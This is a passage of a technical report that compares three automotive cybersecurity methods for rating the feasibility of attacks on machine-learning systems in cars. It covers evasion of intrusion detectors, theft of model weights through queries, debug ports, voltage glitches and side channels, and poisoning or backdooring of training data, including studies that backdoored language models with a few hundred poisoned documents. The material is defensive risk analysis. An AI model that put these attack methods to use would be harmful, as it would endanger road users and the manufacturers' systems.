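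The assumption that the attacker is already on the network is more questionable. The rating includes a moderate window for recording traffic and holding a position on the bus, but no time for breaking in. An attacker who has to install a device in a stranger's parked car has a difficult window (10) by Breier and Hou's standard, which makes the sum 14 and the rating medium. If the attacker instead enters remotely and needs up to six months (17) to do so, the sum is 24 and the rating is low.

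The simulation also leaves some doubt about how well the attack would work in a real car. The simulated vehicle weighs 380 kilograms and travels at 20 km/h, and the same simulation produced the normal traffic for both the attacker and the detectors. Real traffic varies more, which could make the attacker's predictions less accurate or force the manufacturer to make the detectors less sensitive.

Under the attack-vector method, installing a device makes the rating very low. CVSS agrees, with high complexity because the attacker has to record traffic and fit a model first:

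8.22 × 0.20 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.52

Remote entry raises the attack-vector rating to high and changes the CVSS score to 2.22, which is medium. Feasibility is lower under the attack-potential method, because breaking in remotely takes more effort than plugging in a device.

The following table shows the three cases side by side, with local access for the roadside patterns, physical access for the network attack and the published attack-potential sum for the attacker without privileged knowledge:

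| Case | Attack potential | CVSS | Attack vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known pattern beside the road | 1, high | 1.83, low | Low |
| Pattern optimised on one model | 18, medium | 1.05, very low | Low |
| Evasion of the intrusion detector | 8, high | 0.52, very low | Very low |

Attack potential and CVSS contradict each other in all three cases. Attack potential also rates the network attack as easier than the optimised pattern, while the attack-vector method rates it as harder. If the engineer chooses adjacent access for the patterns, no two methods differ by more than one level on either pattern. The three-level difference on the network attack remains if the engineer accepts the published sum of 8. If the engineer rates the window of opportunity as difficult, the difference shrinks to two levels, which still counts as a contradiction.

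### Adding detection to the risk value

Mairaj ud din and Ahmed also rated simpler attacks on the same signal, such as fuzzing, which sends random values and scores only 1 point. Fuzzing gets the same high feasibility rating as the stealthy attack, which scores 8 points. Both attacks have a severe impact, so both receive the maximum risk value of 5. But one learned detector raised an alarm on 99.9 percent of the fuzzing samples. None of the five attack-potential factors, the CVSS metrics or the attack vector covers this difference in detectability.

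Their solution changes the risk value and leaves the feasibility rating as it is. The standard gives an example formula, in which I and F are numbers assigned to the impact and feasibility ratings:

R = 1 + I × F

They insert a third factor, E, which is the share of attack samples that the best detector misses:

R = 1 + I × F × E

I × F is 4 when impact is severe and feasibility is high. The best detector missed 97.6 percent of the stealthy attack's samples, so it barely lowers the attack's risk value.

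| Attack | Highest alarm rate | Risk without detection | Risk with detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stealthy, recorded traffic only | 2.4% | 5 | 4.91 |
| Stealthy, privileged knowledge | 2.2% | 3 | 2.96 |
| Plateau (holds the value constant) | 66.2% | 5 | 2.35 |
| Replay (sends old values again) | 79.2% | 5 | 1.83 |
| Fuzzing (sends random values) | 99.9% | 5 | 1.01 |
| Denial of service (withholds the value) | 100% | 5 | 1.00 |

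The formula distinguishes between attacks that the usual calculation treats as equal. It could work with any of the three rating methods, because it needs only a feasibility level as input. However, it assumes that detecting an attack prevents the harm. In the simulation, fuzzing still pushed the car up to 24.88 metres off course. A risk value of 1.01 is justified only if the car or the driver reacts to the alarm in time.

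The share of samples flagged is also a poor measure of attack detection. The simulation produces a sample every millisecond, so a detector that flags 79 percent of the samples in a replay attack raises hundreds of alarms within the first second, yet the formula keeps about a fifth of the avoidable risk. In the stealthy attack, an alarm rate of 2.4 percent over 9.6 seconds means about 230 alarms, compared with about 96 in normal traffic. A monitor that counted alarms over several seconds might detect the increase. It would be better to base E on the probability that the car detects the attack early enough to respond, but measuring this requires tests of the whole vehicle.

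### Attacks that work only some of the time

Success rates cause a similar problem, because none of the three methods includes them in its rating. The pattern hid the STOP sign from one production car on every drive but failed on the other car that recognises STOP signs. Printing the pattern takes the same effort for both cars, so it scores 1 point on either.

A manufacturer can account for this difference between cars by testing known patterns on its own car before rating the follower. If none of them works, the follower has nothing to repeat, and the rating should assume an attacker who still has to find a working pattern. Three drives are too few for this test, because a pattern that works on 40 percent of drives fails on all three 22 percent of the time (0.6³).

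The success rate can also vary from one approach to the next with the same car. CVSS can reflect this only through attack complexity, which is either low or high. DiffSign's 97 percent success rate fits low complexity, while rates of 45.1 and 5.2 percent both count as high. If the attack requires local access and user interaction, changing the complexity from low to high moves the feasibility rating from low to very low.

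A low success rate protects an individual car better than it protects traffic as a whole. Suppose a sticker hides a STOP sign on 6.6 percent of approaches, the rate that Wang and colleagues calculated for RP2 on its own model. If the approaches are independent, the probability that it works at least once is 1 − 0.934ⁿ for n cars, or about 49 percent for 10 cars and 97 percent for 50. These figures would not hold if the pattern failed because the recogniser always sees the sign clearly from a certain distance, since it would then fail on every car with the same recogniser.

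A company could add the success rate to the risk formula the same way as detection. For a severe impact and high feasibility, an attack on one particular car would have a risk value of 1 + 4 × 0.066 = 1.26. If the attacker needs to succeed against only one of 50 cars, no matter which, the value would be 1 + 4 × 0.97 = 4.88. Rounded to whole numbers, these are the lowest and highest risk values for the same sticker, so the threat scenario has to specify whether the attacker is targeting a particular car or any car.

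## Extraction attacks under the three methods

The optimised pattern in the previous section got 7 of its 18 points for knowledge, because only the manufacturer's perception team was supposed to have the model's parameters. But an attacker can copy a model's behaviour by querying a networked service, read the weights (most of a network's parameters) from a vehicle computer's memory, or infer them from the radiation of the chip that runs the network. Breier and Hou published their ratings of hardware attacks, but the model theft ratings below are illustrative calculations from the Annex G values.

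### Copying a model through queries

Suppose a manufacturer runs a server that identifies traffic signs in images. An attacker sends it many images, records the answers and trains a new network on both. The new network behaves like the original on most images but has different weights.

Other attacks calculate the weights themselves. Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. As the input changes, the output therefore follows straight lines that bend wherever a neuron switches on or off, and the attacker can work out weights from the positions of these bends. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) reports that such attacks rely on high-precision arithmetic, typically 64-bit, and have worked only on fairly small or simple networks. The paper considers the attacks inapplicable to larger image classifiers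 that use 16-bit arithmetic, so an approximate copy is the more realistic threat to a sign recogniser.

*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) points out that the operator of a service can limit the number of queries or make the answers less informative. This can change the rating considerably. Qaiss and colleagues used up to 50,000 labelled images to retrain partly copied image classifiers. A sign recogniser may need more or fewer, but if the attacker needs 50,000 answers, collecting them takes 5 days at 10,000 queries a day and 50 days at 1,000 a day.

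| Factor | 10,000 queries a day | 1,000 queries a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elapsed time, including training | up to one month, 4 | up to six months, 17 |
| Specialist expertise | proficient, 3 | proficient, 3 |
| Knowledge of the item | public, 0 | public, 0 |
| Window of opportunity | moderate, 4 | difficult, 10 |
| Equipment | standard, 0 | standard, 0 |
| Sum and rating | 11, high | 30, very low |

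The limit counts twice because the attacker needs both more time and longer access to the service. The very low rating is justified only if the operator can stop the attacker from opening ten accounts and sending 1,000 queries a day from each.

The attack-vector method rates both versions high because the attacker uses a network. For CVSS, the attacker needs an ordinary account, and the thousands of queries make complexity high:

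8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 1.62

This is a low rating, and the query limit doesn't change it. If the service requires no account, the score rises to 2.22, which is medium.

If there is no such service, an attacker could try to query the car by holding pictures in front of the camera and recording which sign the display shows. At one picture every five seconds, 50,000 pictures would take about 69 hours. The car's owner has unlimited access, so the sum would be 7 and the feasibility rating high. This rating assumes that an attacker can train a useful copy from the final classifications alone, because the display shows nothing else about the model's output.

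### Reading weights from a vehicle computer

An attacker who can read the computer's memory doesn't need to query the model. One way in is a debug port, a connection that engineers need during development and that gives access to memory if the manufacturer leaves it open. The following table gives the sums and ratings that Breier and Hou published for this port and their three other attacks on unprotected hardware:

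| Hardware step | First attacker, spare unit | Follower, spare unit | Follower, workshop | Follower, stranger's car |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading data through an open debug port | 4, high | 3, high | 7, high | 13, high |
| Voltage glitch on an access check | 14, medium | 8, high | 12, high | 18, medium |
| Power analysis of an unprotected cipher | 14, medium | 8, high | 12, high | 18, medium |
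| Electromagnetic pulse during a boot or update check | 27, very low | 11, high | 15, medium | 21, low |

A follower with a spare unit needs only proficient skill (3) to use the debug port. A known voltage glitch also takes up to a week (1) and needs specialised equipment (4). Under CVSS, the debug port scores 0.91 and the other three attacks score 0.52. All four therefore rate very low, the highest rating that either the CVSS or the attack vector method allows for physical access.

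Breier and Hou list proprietary models among the assets worth protecting, but they don't rate the theft of weights. Their values for the debug port and the glitch also apply to this theft if the weights are in readable memory and the attacker can recognise them. Otherwise, the attacker also has to find the weights in memory and decode their format. If this takes an expert (6) up to a month (4), the sum rises to 10 for the debug port, where feasibility is still high, and to 14 for the glitch, where it is medium. Once someone publishes a program that decodes the format, the sums for later attackers return to 3 for the debug port and 8 for the glitch.

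The closest demonstration on a car targeted Tesla's Autopilot computer, which processes the camera images. Three doctoral students at TU Berlin attacked a circuit board from a scrapped vehicle, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Berlin hackers take Tesla's autopilot apart*. Notebookcheck reports that their tools cost €600 and that they briefly lowered the supply voltage by 560 millivolts. The voltage drop made the computer load a version of Linux that allows remote login. According to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2024), the students adjusted the circuit for several months to get the right pulse shape, then spent many hours searching for the right moment within a window of 25 microseconds.

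The table below rates this attack up to the point where the attacker can read memory:

| Factor | First attacker | Follower |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elapsed time | up to six months, 17 | up to one week, 1 |
| Specialist expertise | expert, 6 | proficient, 3 |
| Knowledge of the item | public, 0 | public, 0 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited, 0 | unlimited, 0 |
| Equipment | specialised, 4 | specialised, 4 |
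| Sum and rating | 27, very low | 8, high |

The first attacker's sum is 13 points higher than Breier and Hou's value for a voltage glitch because the work took months instead of weeks. The follower's levels are less certain. Keysight writes that modern commercial equipment would make the results easy to duplicate, but it sells test equipment. Breier and Hou's figure of a week is better supported because it is based on published attacks on other components.

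It is also uncertain whether the students could have copied the networks. The abstract of their Chaos Computer Club talk, *Back in the Driver's Seat*, describes the extraction of "arbitrary code and user data" and mentions machine learning models only as something the hardware protects from competitors. Keysight adds that encryption kept part of the data inaccessible and that proprietary formats made the rest laborious to analyse. The attack therefore shows that someone with a scrapped board can gain extensive access to such a computer, but not that they can read the weights.

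### Why a spare unit gives unlimited access

The window of opportunity depends on whether the attacker needs a particular car. Breier and Hou give an attacker with a spare unit an unlimited window for any asset that is identical in all units. If every car of a type runs the same network, its weights are such an asset. The attacker can buy a control unit from a scrapyard, replace it if it breaks, and work on it at home for months without being near a victim or noticed by an owner.

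This doesn't apply to secrets that differ between cars. One of the keys the TU Berlin students extracted was unique to their board, so it doesn't reveal any other Tesla's key. Extracting the key from a stranger's parked car with a known glitch scores 18 instead of 8, which lowers the rating from high to medium.

Manufacturers can often give each vehicle its own keys, but giving each vehicle its own neural network is much harder. Encrypting the weights with a different key in each vehicle helps only as long as the attacker can't obtain the decrypted weights, which are the same in every vehicle. Using different weights in each vehicle would solve the problem, but the manufacturer would have to test every version for safety.

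*Systematic Risk Characterisation of Hardware Threats to Automotive Systems* (Pickford, Attale and colleagues) describes hardware attacks as relatively difficult because the window of opportunity is smaller. The smaller window applies to an attacker who has to open a victim's car, but not to one who steals weights from a spare unit.

However, few spare units may be available for a new car model, and a scrapped board contains the network from its last software update, which is outdated if the manufacturer has since retrained it. An attacker who buys or already owns a working car avoids both problems and still has an unlimited window of opportunity, but risks damaging something much more expensive.

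### Inferring weights from physical leakage

A chip's power consumption and electromagnetic radiation vary slightly with the numbers it processes. The attacker feeds known inputs to the network and records the signal during each run as a "trace". For every possible value of a weight, the attacker calculates how the signal should vary, then keeps the value whose predicted signal best matches the traces. The attacker recovers the weights one at a time, layer by layer, because each layer's inputs depend on the weights in earlier layers.

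Researchers have tried this on Nvidia's Jetson boards, small computers for robots and other embedded systems. *BarraCUDA*, an attack described in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), used about 15 million traces recorded over ten days. The attacker had to know the network's architecture and choose its inputs. Horvath and colleagues needed 100,000 to 300,000 traces on average on a newer board, by modelling the combined signal of calculations that run in parallel. They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network, using a probe, an amplifier and an oscilloscope that takes 20 billion samples per second. At BarraCUDA's recording speed, 300,000 traces would take about five hours.

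A sign recogniser has many more weights and layers. *Guess My Weight* (2026) presents an attack that aims to recover a 32-bit weight exactly, but one exact weight is a long way from a complete model. Qaiss and colleagues know of no attack that has recovered all layers of a realistic trained network from an embedded device. To find out why, they simulated the attack with perfect measurements:

| Target | Layers | Traces needed without noise |
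| --- | --- | --- |
| AES encryption key, exact | – | fewer than 10 |
| Small image classifier, equally accurate copy | 8 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 image classifier, equally accurate copy | 11 | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 image classifier, equally accurate copy | 21 | more than 200,000 |

The number of traces grew exponentially with depth. Deeper layers receive less varied inputs, which makes it harder to tell one possible weight from another. Rounding can also make two neighbouring values produce the same result. The failed attempt on ResNet-18 already cost more than $5,000 in computing.

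Noise makes the attack much harder. Qaiss and colleagues estimated the noise in BarraCUDA's measurements and simulated 12.24 million traces. When the weights were random and the attacker was given the correct earlier weights at each step, the attack recovered about 86 percent of the first layer and 76 percent of the second. On a trained network, where the attacker had to rely on weights recovered earlier, it recovered only 33.9 percent of the first layer and 1.74 percent of the second. Success on random weights is therefore weak evidence of how well the attack would work on a car's network.

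For the same reason, Breier and Hou's rating for power analysis of a cipher shouldn't be applied to stealing a network's weights. Their follower scores 8 points because the procedure for stealing a key is known. Nobody has published a complete procedure for stealing a large trained network by power analysis, so the rating has to assume an attacker who develops one. That attacker needs more than six months (19 points), multiple experts (8) and specialised equipment (4). Public knowledge and an unlimited window add no points, so the total is 31. All three methods then rate the attack's feasibility as very low, but only the attack potential method does so because of the work involved.

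This rating may be too optimistic for the manufacturer for two reasons. First, Qaiss and colleagues simulated floating-point numbers and say that whole-number weights may be easier to recover. Horvath and colleagues recovered weights that were 8-bit whole numbers, so a car's computer that uses such numbers may be more vulnerable than the simulation suggests. Second, an attacker may not need to recover the whole model. Qaiss and colleagues kept the layers they had recovered without noise and retrained the rest. The more layers they kept, the less training data they needed and the more often manipulated images designed on the copy also fooled the original.

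Horvath and colleagues also measured leakage from a desktop graphics card with an antenna one metre away, behind glass. Even with two million traces and seven neighbouring weights already known, the correct value ranked first for only one of three weights. They don't consider the attack practical yet. An antenna at that distance doesn't touch the computer, so the physical vector no longer fits FIRST's definition. If an engineer chooses adjacent access instead, the attack-vector rating rises from very low to medium, and the CVSS value rises from 0.52 to 1.62, which is rated low. Both methods then rate the attack as easier from a metre away than with a probe on the chip, although attacking from a metre away is much harder.

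### Which theft to prevent first

The following table compares the extraction attacks. The attack-potential sums for the debug port and the glitch come from Breier and Hou, and are applied here to model weights under the assumptions above.

| Case | Attack potential | CVSS | Attack vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copy through 10,000 queries a day | 11, high | 1.62, low | High |
| Open debug port, follower | 3, high | 0.91, very low | Very low |
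| Known voltage glitch, follower | 8, high | 0.52, very low | Very low |
| Leakage with a probe, whole network | 31, very low | 0.52, very low | Very low |

Attack potential and CVSS give conflicting ratings in the first three cases, and the CVSS and attack-vector ratings for the copy are also two levels apart. CVSS and attack vector both rank the copy as easier than reading an open debug port, while the attack-potential sums rank it as harder.

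Breier and Hou propose comparing attack paths without the points. One path dominates another if it requires no higher level on any of the five factors and can cause at least as much damage. The open debug port dominates the other three attacks because using it takes less than a day, standard equipment and at most proficient skill, and gives the attacker the exact weights. While the port is open, limiting queries or shielding the chip does little to prevent theft. A manufacturer that relied on the attack-vector method would secure the server first and could leave the port open.

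After closing the port, the manufacturer has to compare the remaining attack paths again. The known glitch attack needs specialised equipment, so it isn't easier than copying the model through queries on every factor. Both paths have high feasibility ratings, so both need attention.

### What the attack path ends in

The risk also depends on what the attacker does with the weights. If the attack path ends with the theft, the impact on road users is probably negligible, and the example matrix gives a risk value of 1 even when feasibility is high. If the company has added an impact category for its own losses and rates the theft as major, the value is 4 at the same feasibility.

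The impact can be severe if the weights help somebody cause a collision, just as Breier and Hou give a stolen key a safety impact only if it opens a path to a safety-relevant function. Suppose the attacker repeats a known glitch on a spare computer, reads the weights with a published program and uses them to optimise a pattern. The whole path takes less than a month:

| Factor | Theft alone | Pattern, weights already known | Whole path |
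| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elapsed time | up to one week, 1 | up to one month, 4 | up to one month, 4 |
| Specialist expertise | proficient, 3 | expert, 6 | expert, 6 |
| Knowledge of the item | public, 0 | public, 0 | public, 0 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited, 0 | easy, 1 | easy, 1 |
| Equipment | specialised, 4 | standard, 0 | specialised, 4 |
| Sum and rating | 8, high | 11, high | 15, medium |

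Each step rates high, but the whole path rates medium because the attacker needs both the expert's skill and the specialised equipment. The EVITA rule, which gives a path the rating of its hardest step, would rate it high. For a severe impact, the risk value is 4 if the path rates medium and 5 if it rates high. If the two steps together take five weeks, the sum for the whole path is 28, the rating is very low and the risk value is 2.

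Knowledge scores 0 because the path already includes the work of getting the weights. Adding 7 points for confidential parameters would count that work twice, as described earlier, and would give 22 points and a low rating.

The attack-vector and CVSS ratings depend on which step determines the vector. If it is the theft, both ratings are very low. If it is the pattern, the attack-vector rating is low and the CVSS score is 1.05, still very low. The physical vector is misleading because the attacker never touches the victim's car.

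An attacker does not need to steal the weights if a published pattern already fools the car, because putting up the pattern can cause the same collision and takes no more effort on any factor than stealing the weights first. Theft matters more for cars that resist known patterns, as most did in Wang and colleagues' tests, but it is still unclear how much the weights would help against those cars.

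The end of the path also affects how much testing the hardware needs. Breier and Hou require stronger evidence of protection when a successful attack on one unit exposes others. Under their rules, a theft with negligible impact needs only a written justification. If the same theft can lead to a collision, the manufacturer must show by testing that the computer resists it. Until the results are available, the glitch keeps its high rating, even if the supplier says the chip is protected.

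Once somebody publishes the weights, an attacker only has to design and place the pattern. The attack path's sum drops from 15 to 11, which raises the feasibility rating from medium to high. The manufacturer would have to rate the evasion attack again, and might have to retrain the network to make the published copy less useful.

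## Poisoning attacks under the three methods

Retraining a network after a theft only helps if the manufacturer can rely on its training data. An attacker can poison that data by planting altered images in a public collection that a developer later uses, or by staging scenes for customers' cars to record and send to the manufacturer. An insider can change the images or labels directly. The ratings for these three cases are illustrative calculations from the Annex G values.

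### Whether the training system belongs to the item

ISO/SAE 21434 limits the item to equipment and software in the vehicle. The trained network in the car is therefore part of the item, but the servers that store the images and train the network are not.

The definition of an attack path does not limit where the attacker's steps take place. The network's parameters are an asset in the car, and altered training data damage their integrity. An engineer can therefore include poisoning as an attack path without treating the server as part of the item.

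The limit matters more when the manufacturer decides what to do about the risk. The standard contains no requirements for a training server, such as rules on who may add images. Companies must provide evidence that their tools don't harm cybersecurity, but this requirement plausibly covers labelling software and not the images. If a supplier trains the network, the agreement dividing the security work between the two companies can make the supplier responsible for checking the data.

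A manufacturer can also add protection inside the car, where the standard clearly applies. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) suggests checking a model's output against a second model or another source, such as a lidar sensor, instead of retraining the model at high cost. Lidar can't read a speed limit, but a stored map of speed limits could provide the same kind of check.

A company that limits its analysis to the standard's scope may still have to address these servers for type approval. According to Trend Micro's *A Roadmap to Secure Connected Cars*, Annex 5 of UN Regulation No. 155 lists 69 attack vectors, including threats against back-end servers. It is less clear whether a server that only trains models counts as a back-end server.

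There is also less guidance on rating poisoning attacks. Breier and Hou exclude supply-chain manipulation from their reference values and say it needs its own interpretation of feasibility, because the attacker's opportunities and the available evidence differ. For example, their figure of one week for repeating a known hardware attack doesn't apply to poisoning.

### Whose access the vector describes

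In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters data in one place and the harm occurs in another. According to Abouelnaga and Jakobs, the attack-vector method rates the logical and physical distance between the attacker and "the item or the component". The item is in the car, but the attacker may never have access to it, because the manufacturer installs the poisoned network at the factory or through a genuine update.

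CVSS handles poisoning better because it separates the vulnerable component from the affected component. The attack vector describes how the attacker reaches the training system, which is the vulnerable component. The car is the affected component, so the scope probably changes, in which case the higher Privileges Required weights apply.

A backdoor makes the network misbehave only when a trigger appears. According to *Threat Modeling for AI*, the attacker must control both the training data and the inputs to the finished model. If the trigger is a sticker on a road sign, the attacker uploads training images over a network and later puts up the sticker. The attack-vector method rates the upload high. If the sticker counts as local access, the method rates that step low, and the whole path is then low under the EVITA rule.

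The second step is unnecessary if the trigger occurs in traffic anyway. *BadDreamer* (2026) uses a delivery rider with a yellow helmet, and *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) uses patterns that resemble mud or traffic cones. An attacker who doesn't care which car crashes can wait for such a trigger to appear. The ratings below therefore cover only altering the data.

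### A poisoned sign classifier

Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, measured the effort and damage of a poisoning attack on a classifier for German road signs. They used a clean-label backdoor attack, in which the altered images keep labels that look correct to a person checking them. They poisoned a random half of the training images, aiming to make the network assign all of them to one class. Accuracy fell from 0.94 with the original data to 0.06 with the poisoned data.

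They recorded the attacker's effort in three forms:

- **Steps.** The attacker has to complete 21 sub-goals, such as choosing a backdoor and training a substitute classifier.
- **Time.** The attack took 1,037 seconds, or about 17 minutes, including the training of the network.
- **Computing resources.** The attack used 9 percent of the processor and about 8.1 gigabytes of graphics memory on an ordinary desktop computer.

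Schröder and Breier conclude that these values can't be combined into one number because seconds, megabytes and steps have no common unit. The attack-potential method avoids this problem by assigning points to each kind of effort, but the number of points a month of work gets relative to an expert's skill is a convention. Schröder and Breier's step count has a similar weakness, since choosing a backdoor counts as much as training a classifier.

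The paper combines the damage into one number, 4.62, which it describes as the sum of the four inverted accuracy measures. But the published measures add up to only 3.89, and four values between 0 and 1 can't add up to more than 4. The individual measurements are therefore more useful than the total.

Under Annex G, the measured part of the attack would score 3 points: less than a day (0), a proficient user of a published toolbox (3), public knowledge (0), an unlimited window of opportunity (0) and standard equipment (0). The feasibility rating would be high. But this score is for an attacker who already controls half the training data and trains the network personally. In a production pipeline, the attacker would first have to get the poisoned images into the training data, and the manufacturer would train the network.

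The classifier was also much simpler than a production system, with two convolutional layers and input images of 30 by 30 pixels. Schröder and Breier left out countermeasures to find the greatest possible damage. They don't report separately how well the poisoned network classified clean images. If its accuracy on those had also dropped to 0.06, a routine test would have revealed the attack before any car received the network.

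### How many poisoned samples are enough

An attacker may need to poison far less than half the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. For every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not. For the largest models, which trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text.

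*SilentCall* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 161 training runs with language-model agents, which can operate other software. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49 percent of the data. Backdoors became common from about 1,000 examples. For much simpler models, *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) gives a proof that one poisoned sample can be enough to implant a backdoor.

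The experiments on driving models report shares instead of numbers:

- *BadDreamer* poisoned 2.5 and 5 percent of the data used to fine-tune a model that predicts how a traffic scene will develop. The attack worked better at the higher share. The rider with the yellow helmet triggered it in 86.2 percent of cases from input to driving decision.
- *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* used triggers in about 1 percent of the data.
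- *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) poisoned 10 to 40 percent of the recorded trips from which a driving agent learned. The trigger was a movement pattern of other vehicles, and patterns with more vehicles required a higher share.
- *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also found that success rose steeply with the share, at a small cost to the model's normal performance.

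These results don't contradict the language-model experiments. In a data set of fixed size, raising the share of poisoned examples also raises their number, so an experiment can only show which one matters by also varying the amount of clean data. Souly et al. and *SilentCall* did this, but for text.

The difference matters for elapsed time. Suppose a manufacturer trains on one million images and an attacker can plant 200 a day:

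| Requirement | Altered images | Days | Points for elapsed time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed number, as in *SilentCall* | 1,000 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 percent, as for lane detection | 10,000 | 50 | 17 |
| 2.5 percent, as in *BadDreamer* | 25,000 | 125 | 17 |
| 50 percent, as in Schröder and Breier | 500,000 | 2,500 | 19 |

Collecting more clean images protects the manufacturer only if the attacker must poison a certain share of the data set rather than a fixed number of images. In that case, doubling the data set doubles the number of images the attacker must poison.

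### Planting images in public data

Souly and colleagues, citing earlier work, consider it feasible for an attacker to alter parts of the public web that developers use for training. The same could apply to photographs of road signs that a developer downloads. The table below assumes that about 1,000 images are enough for the attack. It compares a developer that keeps its sources secret with one whose sources are known, for example because it named them in a publication.

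| Factor | Sources unknown | Sources known |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elapsed time, including the wait for the next collection | up to six months, 17 | up to six months, 17 |
| Specialist expertise | proficient, 3 | proficient, 3 |
| Knowledge of the item | confidential, 7 | public, 0 |
| Window of opportunity | difficult, 10 | moderate, 4 |
| Equipment | standard, 0 | standard, 0 |
| Sum and rating | 37, very low | 24, low |

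The window of opportunity depends on how long the images must stay online before the developer collects them. If the attacker doesn't know where or when the developer will collect them, the images may have to stay online for more than a month, so the window is rated "difficult" rather than "unlimited", even though the attacker can upload at any time. If the attacker knows the source and the approximate date, a few weeks are enough.

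The attack-vector method rates both versions high because the attacker uses a network. For the developer with secret sources, the two methods therefore give ratings at opposite ends of the scale. For CVSS, complexity is high because the developer may not select the images, and the attacker needs no account:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 2.22

This rating is medium, but if a person at the company has to choose and download the collection, user interaction is required and the score falls to 1.62, which is low. Neither score changes when the developer's sources become known, so keeping them secret counts in the developer's favor only under the attack-potential method.

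The size of the contradiction depends largely on the months of waiting. The Common Criteria definition of elapsed time leaves open whether waiting counts as carrying out the attack. An attacker who has uploaded the images can do other things until the developer collects them. If only the work counts and it takes up to a month (4 points), the sum drops by 13 points in both versions. The attack then gets 24 points and a low rating if the developer's sources are secret, and 11 points and a high rating if they are known.

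Counting only the work, not the waiting, seems more reasonable because the points are supposed to measure effort. The rating then differs from the attack-vector method's by only two levels for secret sources and matches it for known ones. Treating the window of opportunity as unlimited would change only one of the four ratings. An attack on secret sources, with waiting not counted, would score 14 and rate medium.

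Knowing the sources also removes 13 points, 7 for knowledge and 6 for the window of opportunity. Mairaj ud din and Ahmed's two attackers on the in-vehicle network differ by the same amount. The attack becomes much more feasible without any change to the car, so the manufacturer should rate the poisoning path again if a supplier names its training data in a brochure or research paper.

If the attacker needs 10,000 images (1 percent of a million) instead of 1,000, planting them takes 50 days, and that time alone adds 17 points. The rating is then low, even with known sources. Whether the rating is high or low therefore depends on how many poisoned samples the attack needs, which the language-model experiments measured but the driving experiments did not.

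### Staging scenes for the fleet to record

Some manufacturers improve their networks with images from customers' cars. An attacker could put marked signs beside a road and wait for these cars to record them. *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* (2025) describes a comparable attack in a factory. Researchers played certain sound frequencies at the sensors of a system that was learning a machine's normal vibrations. The system later classified abnormal vibrations as normal.

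That system learned directly from its sensors, while a car manufacturer can select and label the recordings before training. If a person labels a marked stop sign as a stop sign, the network learns to ignore the mark, the opposite of what the attacker wants. The attack is more plausible if the labels come from the current network's output or from the driver's behaviour. If they come from the network's output, the attacker could choose a pattern that already fools the current network, so that its mistake becomes the label for the next version.

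The time needed depends on how many cars pass and how many images each one uploads. If 40 cars of the right brand pass each day and each uploads one image, 1,000 images take 25 days. An attacker who drives only one car past the signs and gets five images uploaded a day needs 200 days.

The roadside version scores 34 points, which gives a very low feasibility rating: up to six months including the wait for retraining (17), an expert (6), confidential knowledge of how the manufacturer selects and labels images (7), a moderate window of opportunity (4) and standard equipment (0). Without the wait, elapsed time falls to 4 points and the total to 21, which raises the rating to low. The expertise level assumes the attacker has to develop the method, since the factory experiment is not a procedure for attacking cars.

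Under the other two methods, this case is similar to an evasion sticker because the attack goes through the camera. With local access and user interaction, the attack-vector rating is low and the CVSS rating is very low, with a score of 1.05. The three methods agree to within one level, but the attack-vector and CVSS ratings depend on the attacker's access to a camera. They would stay the same even if a person checked every label, which would probably make the attack fail.

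Gupta and Passerone list another route, in which an attacker intercepts data between collection and storage. If a car owner alters recordings before the car uploads them, the vector changes to network and the attack-vector rating rises to high. The car needs an account with the manufacturer's server, so the CVSS score is 1.62, or 1.78 with a change of scope, both of which are low. The attack-vector method rates the owner's attack two levels higher than putting up a sign, although getting control of the car's recordings can take considerably more work.

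### An insider with access to the labels

Souly and colleagues point out that developers of language models hire outside companies to produce some of their training data, and that attackers could infiltrate these companies. They add that researchers have studied the feasibility of such infiltration less than that of altering public data. A carmaker that outsources the labelling of road-sign images would face a similar risk.

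The next table compares a labeller with an ordinary account and an outsider who has to break into the same data store:

| Factor | Labeller | Outsider |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elapsed time | up to one month, 4 | up to six months, 17 |
| Specialist expertise | proficient, 3 | expert, 6 |
| Knowledge of the item | confidential, 7 | confidential, 7 |
| Window of opportunity | easy, 1 | difficult, 10 |
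| Equipment | standard, 0 | standard, 0 |
| Sum and rating | 15, medium | 40, very low |

A labeller who changes 50 labels per working day needs about 20 working days to change 1,000, and can schedule the work shortly before the next training run. The 7 points for knowledge are open to dispute because the labeller already has the confidential information. If this factor scored 0, the sum would be 8 and the feasibility rating would be high.

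The attack-vector method gives the two attackers the same high rating if both reach the data store over the internet. If the company moves the store to a restricted internal network, the vector becomes adjacent and both ratings fall to medium, although the move does nothing to stop the labeller.

CVSS can distinguish them through the privileges metric. The scores below assume network access, low complexity and no user interaction:

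| Attacker | Privileges required | CVSS, scope unchanged | CVSS, scope changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outsider who finds the store open to everyone | none | 3.89, high | 3.89, high |
| Labeller with an ordinary account | low | 2.84, medium | 3.11, high |
| Administrator of the data store | high | 1.23, low | 2.29, medium |

The metric describes the rights an attack requires, not how hard they are for a particular person to get. This works for an outsider, who has to steal an account first, because an administrator's account is usually harder to steal. The order is misleading for an insider. The administrator already has the account and could probably alter more data than the labeller with less risk of discovery, but gets the lowest rating.

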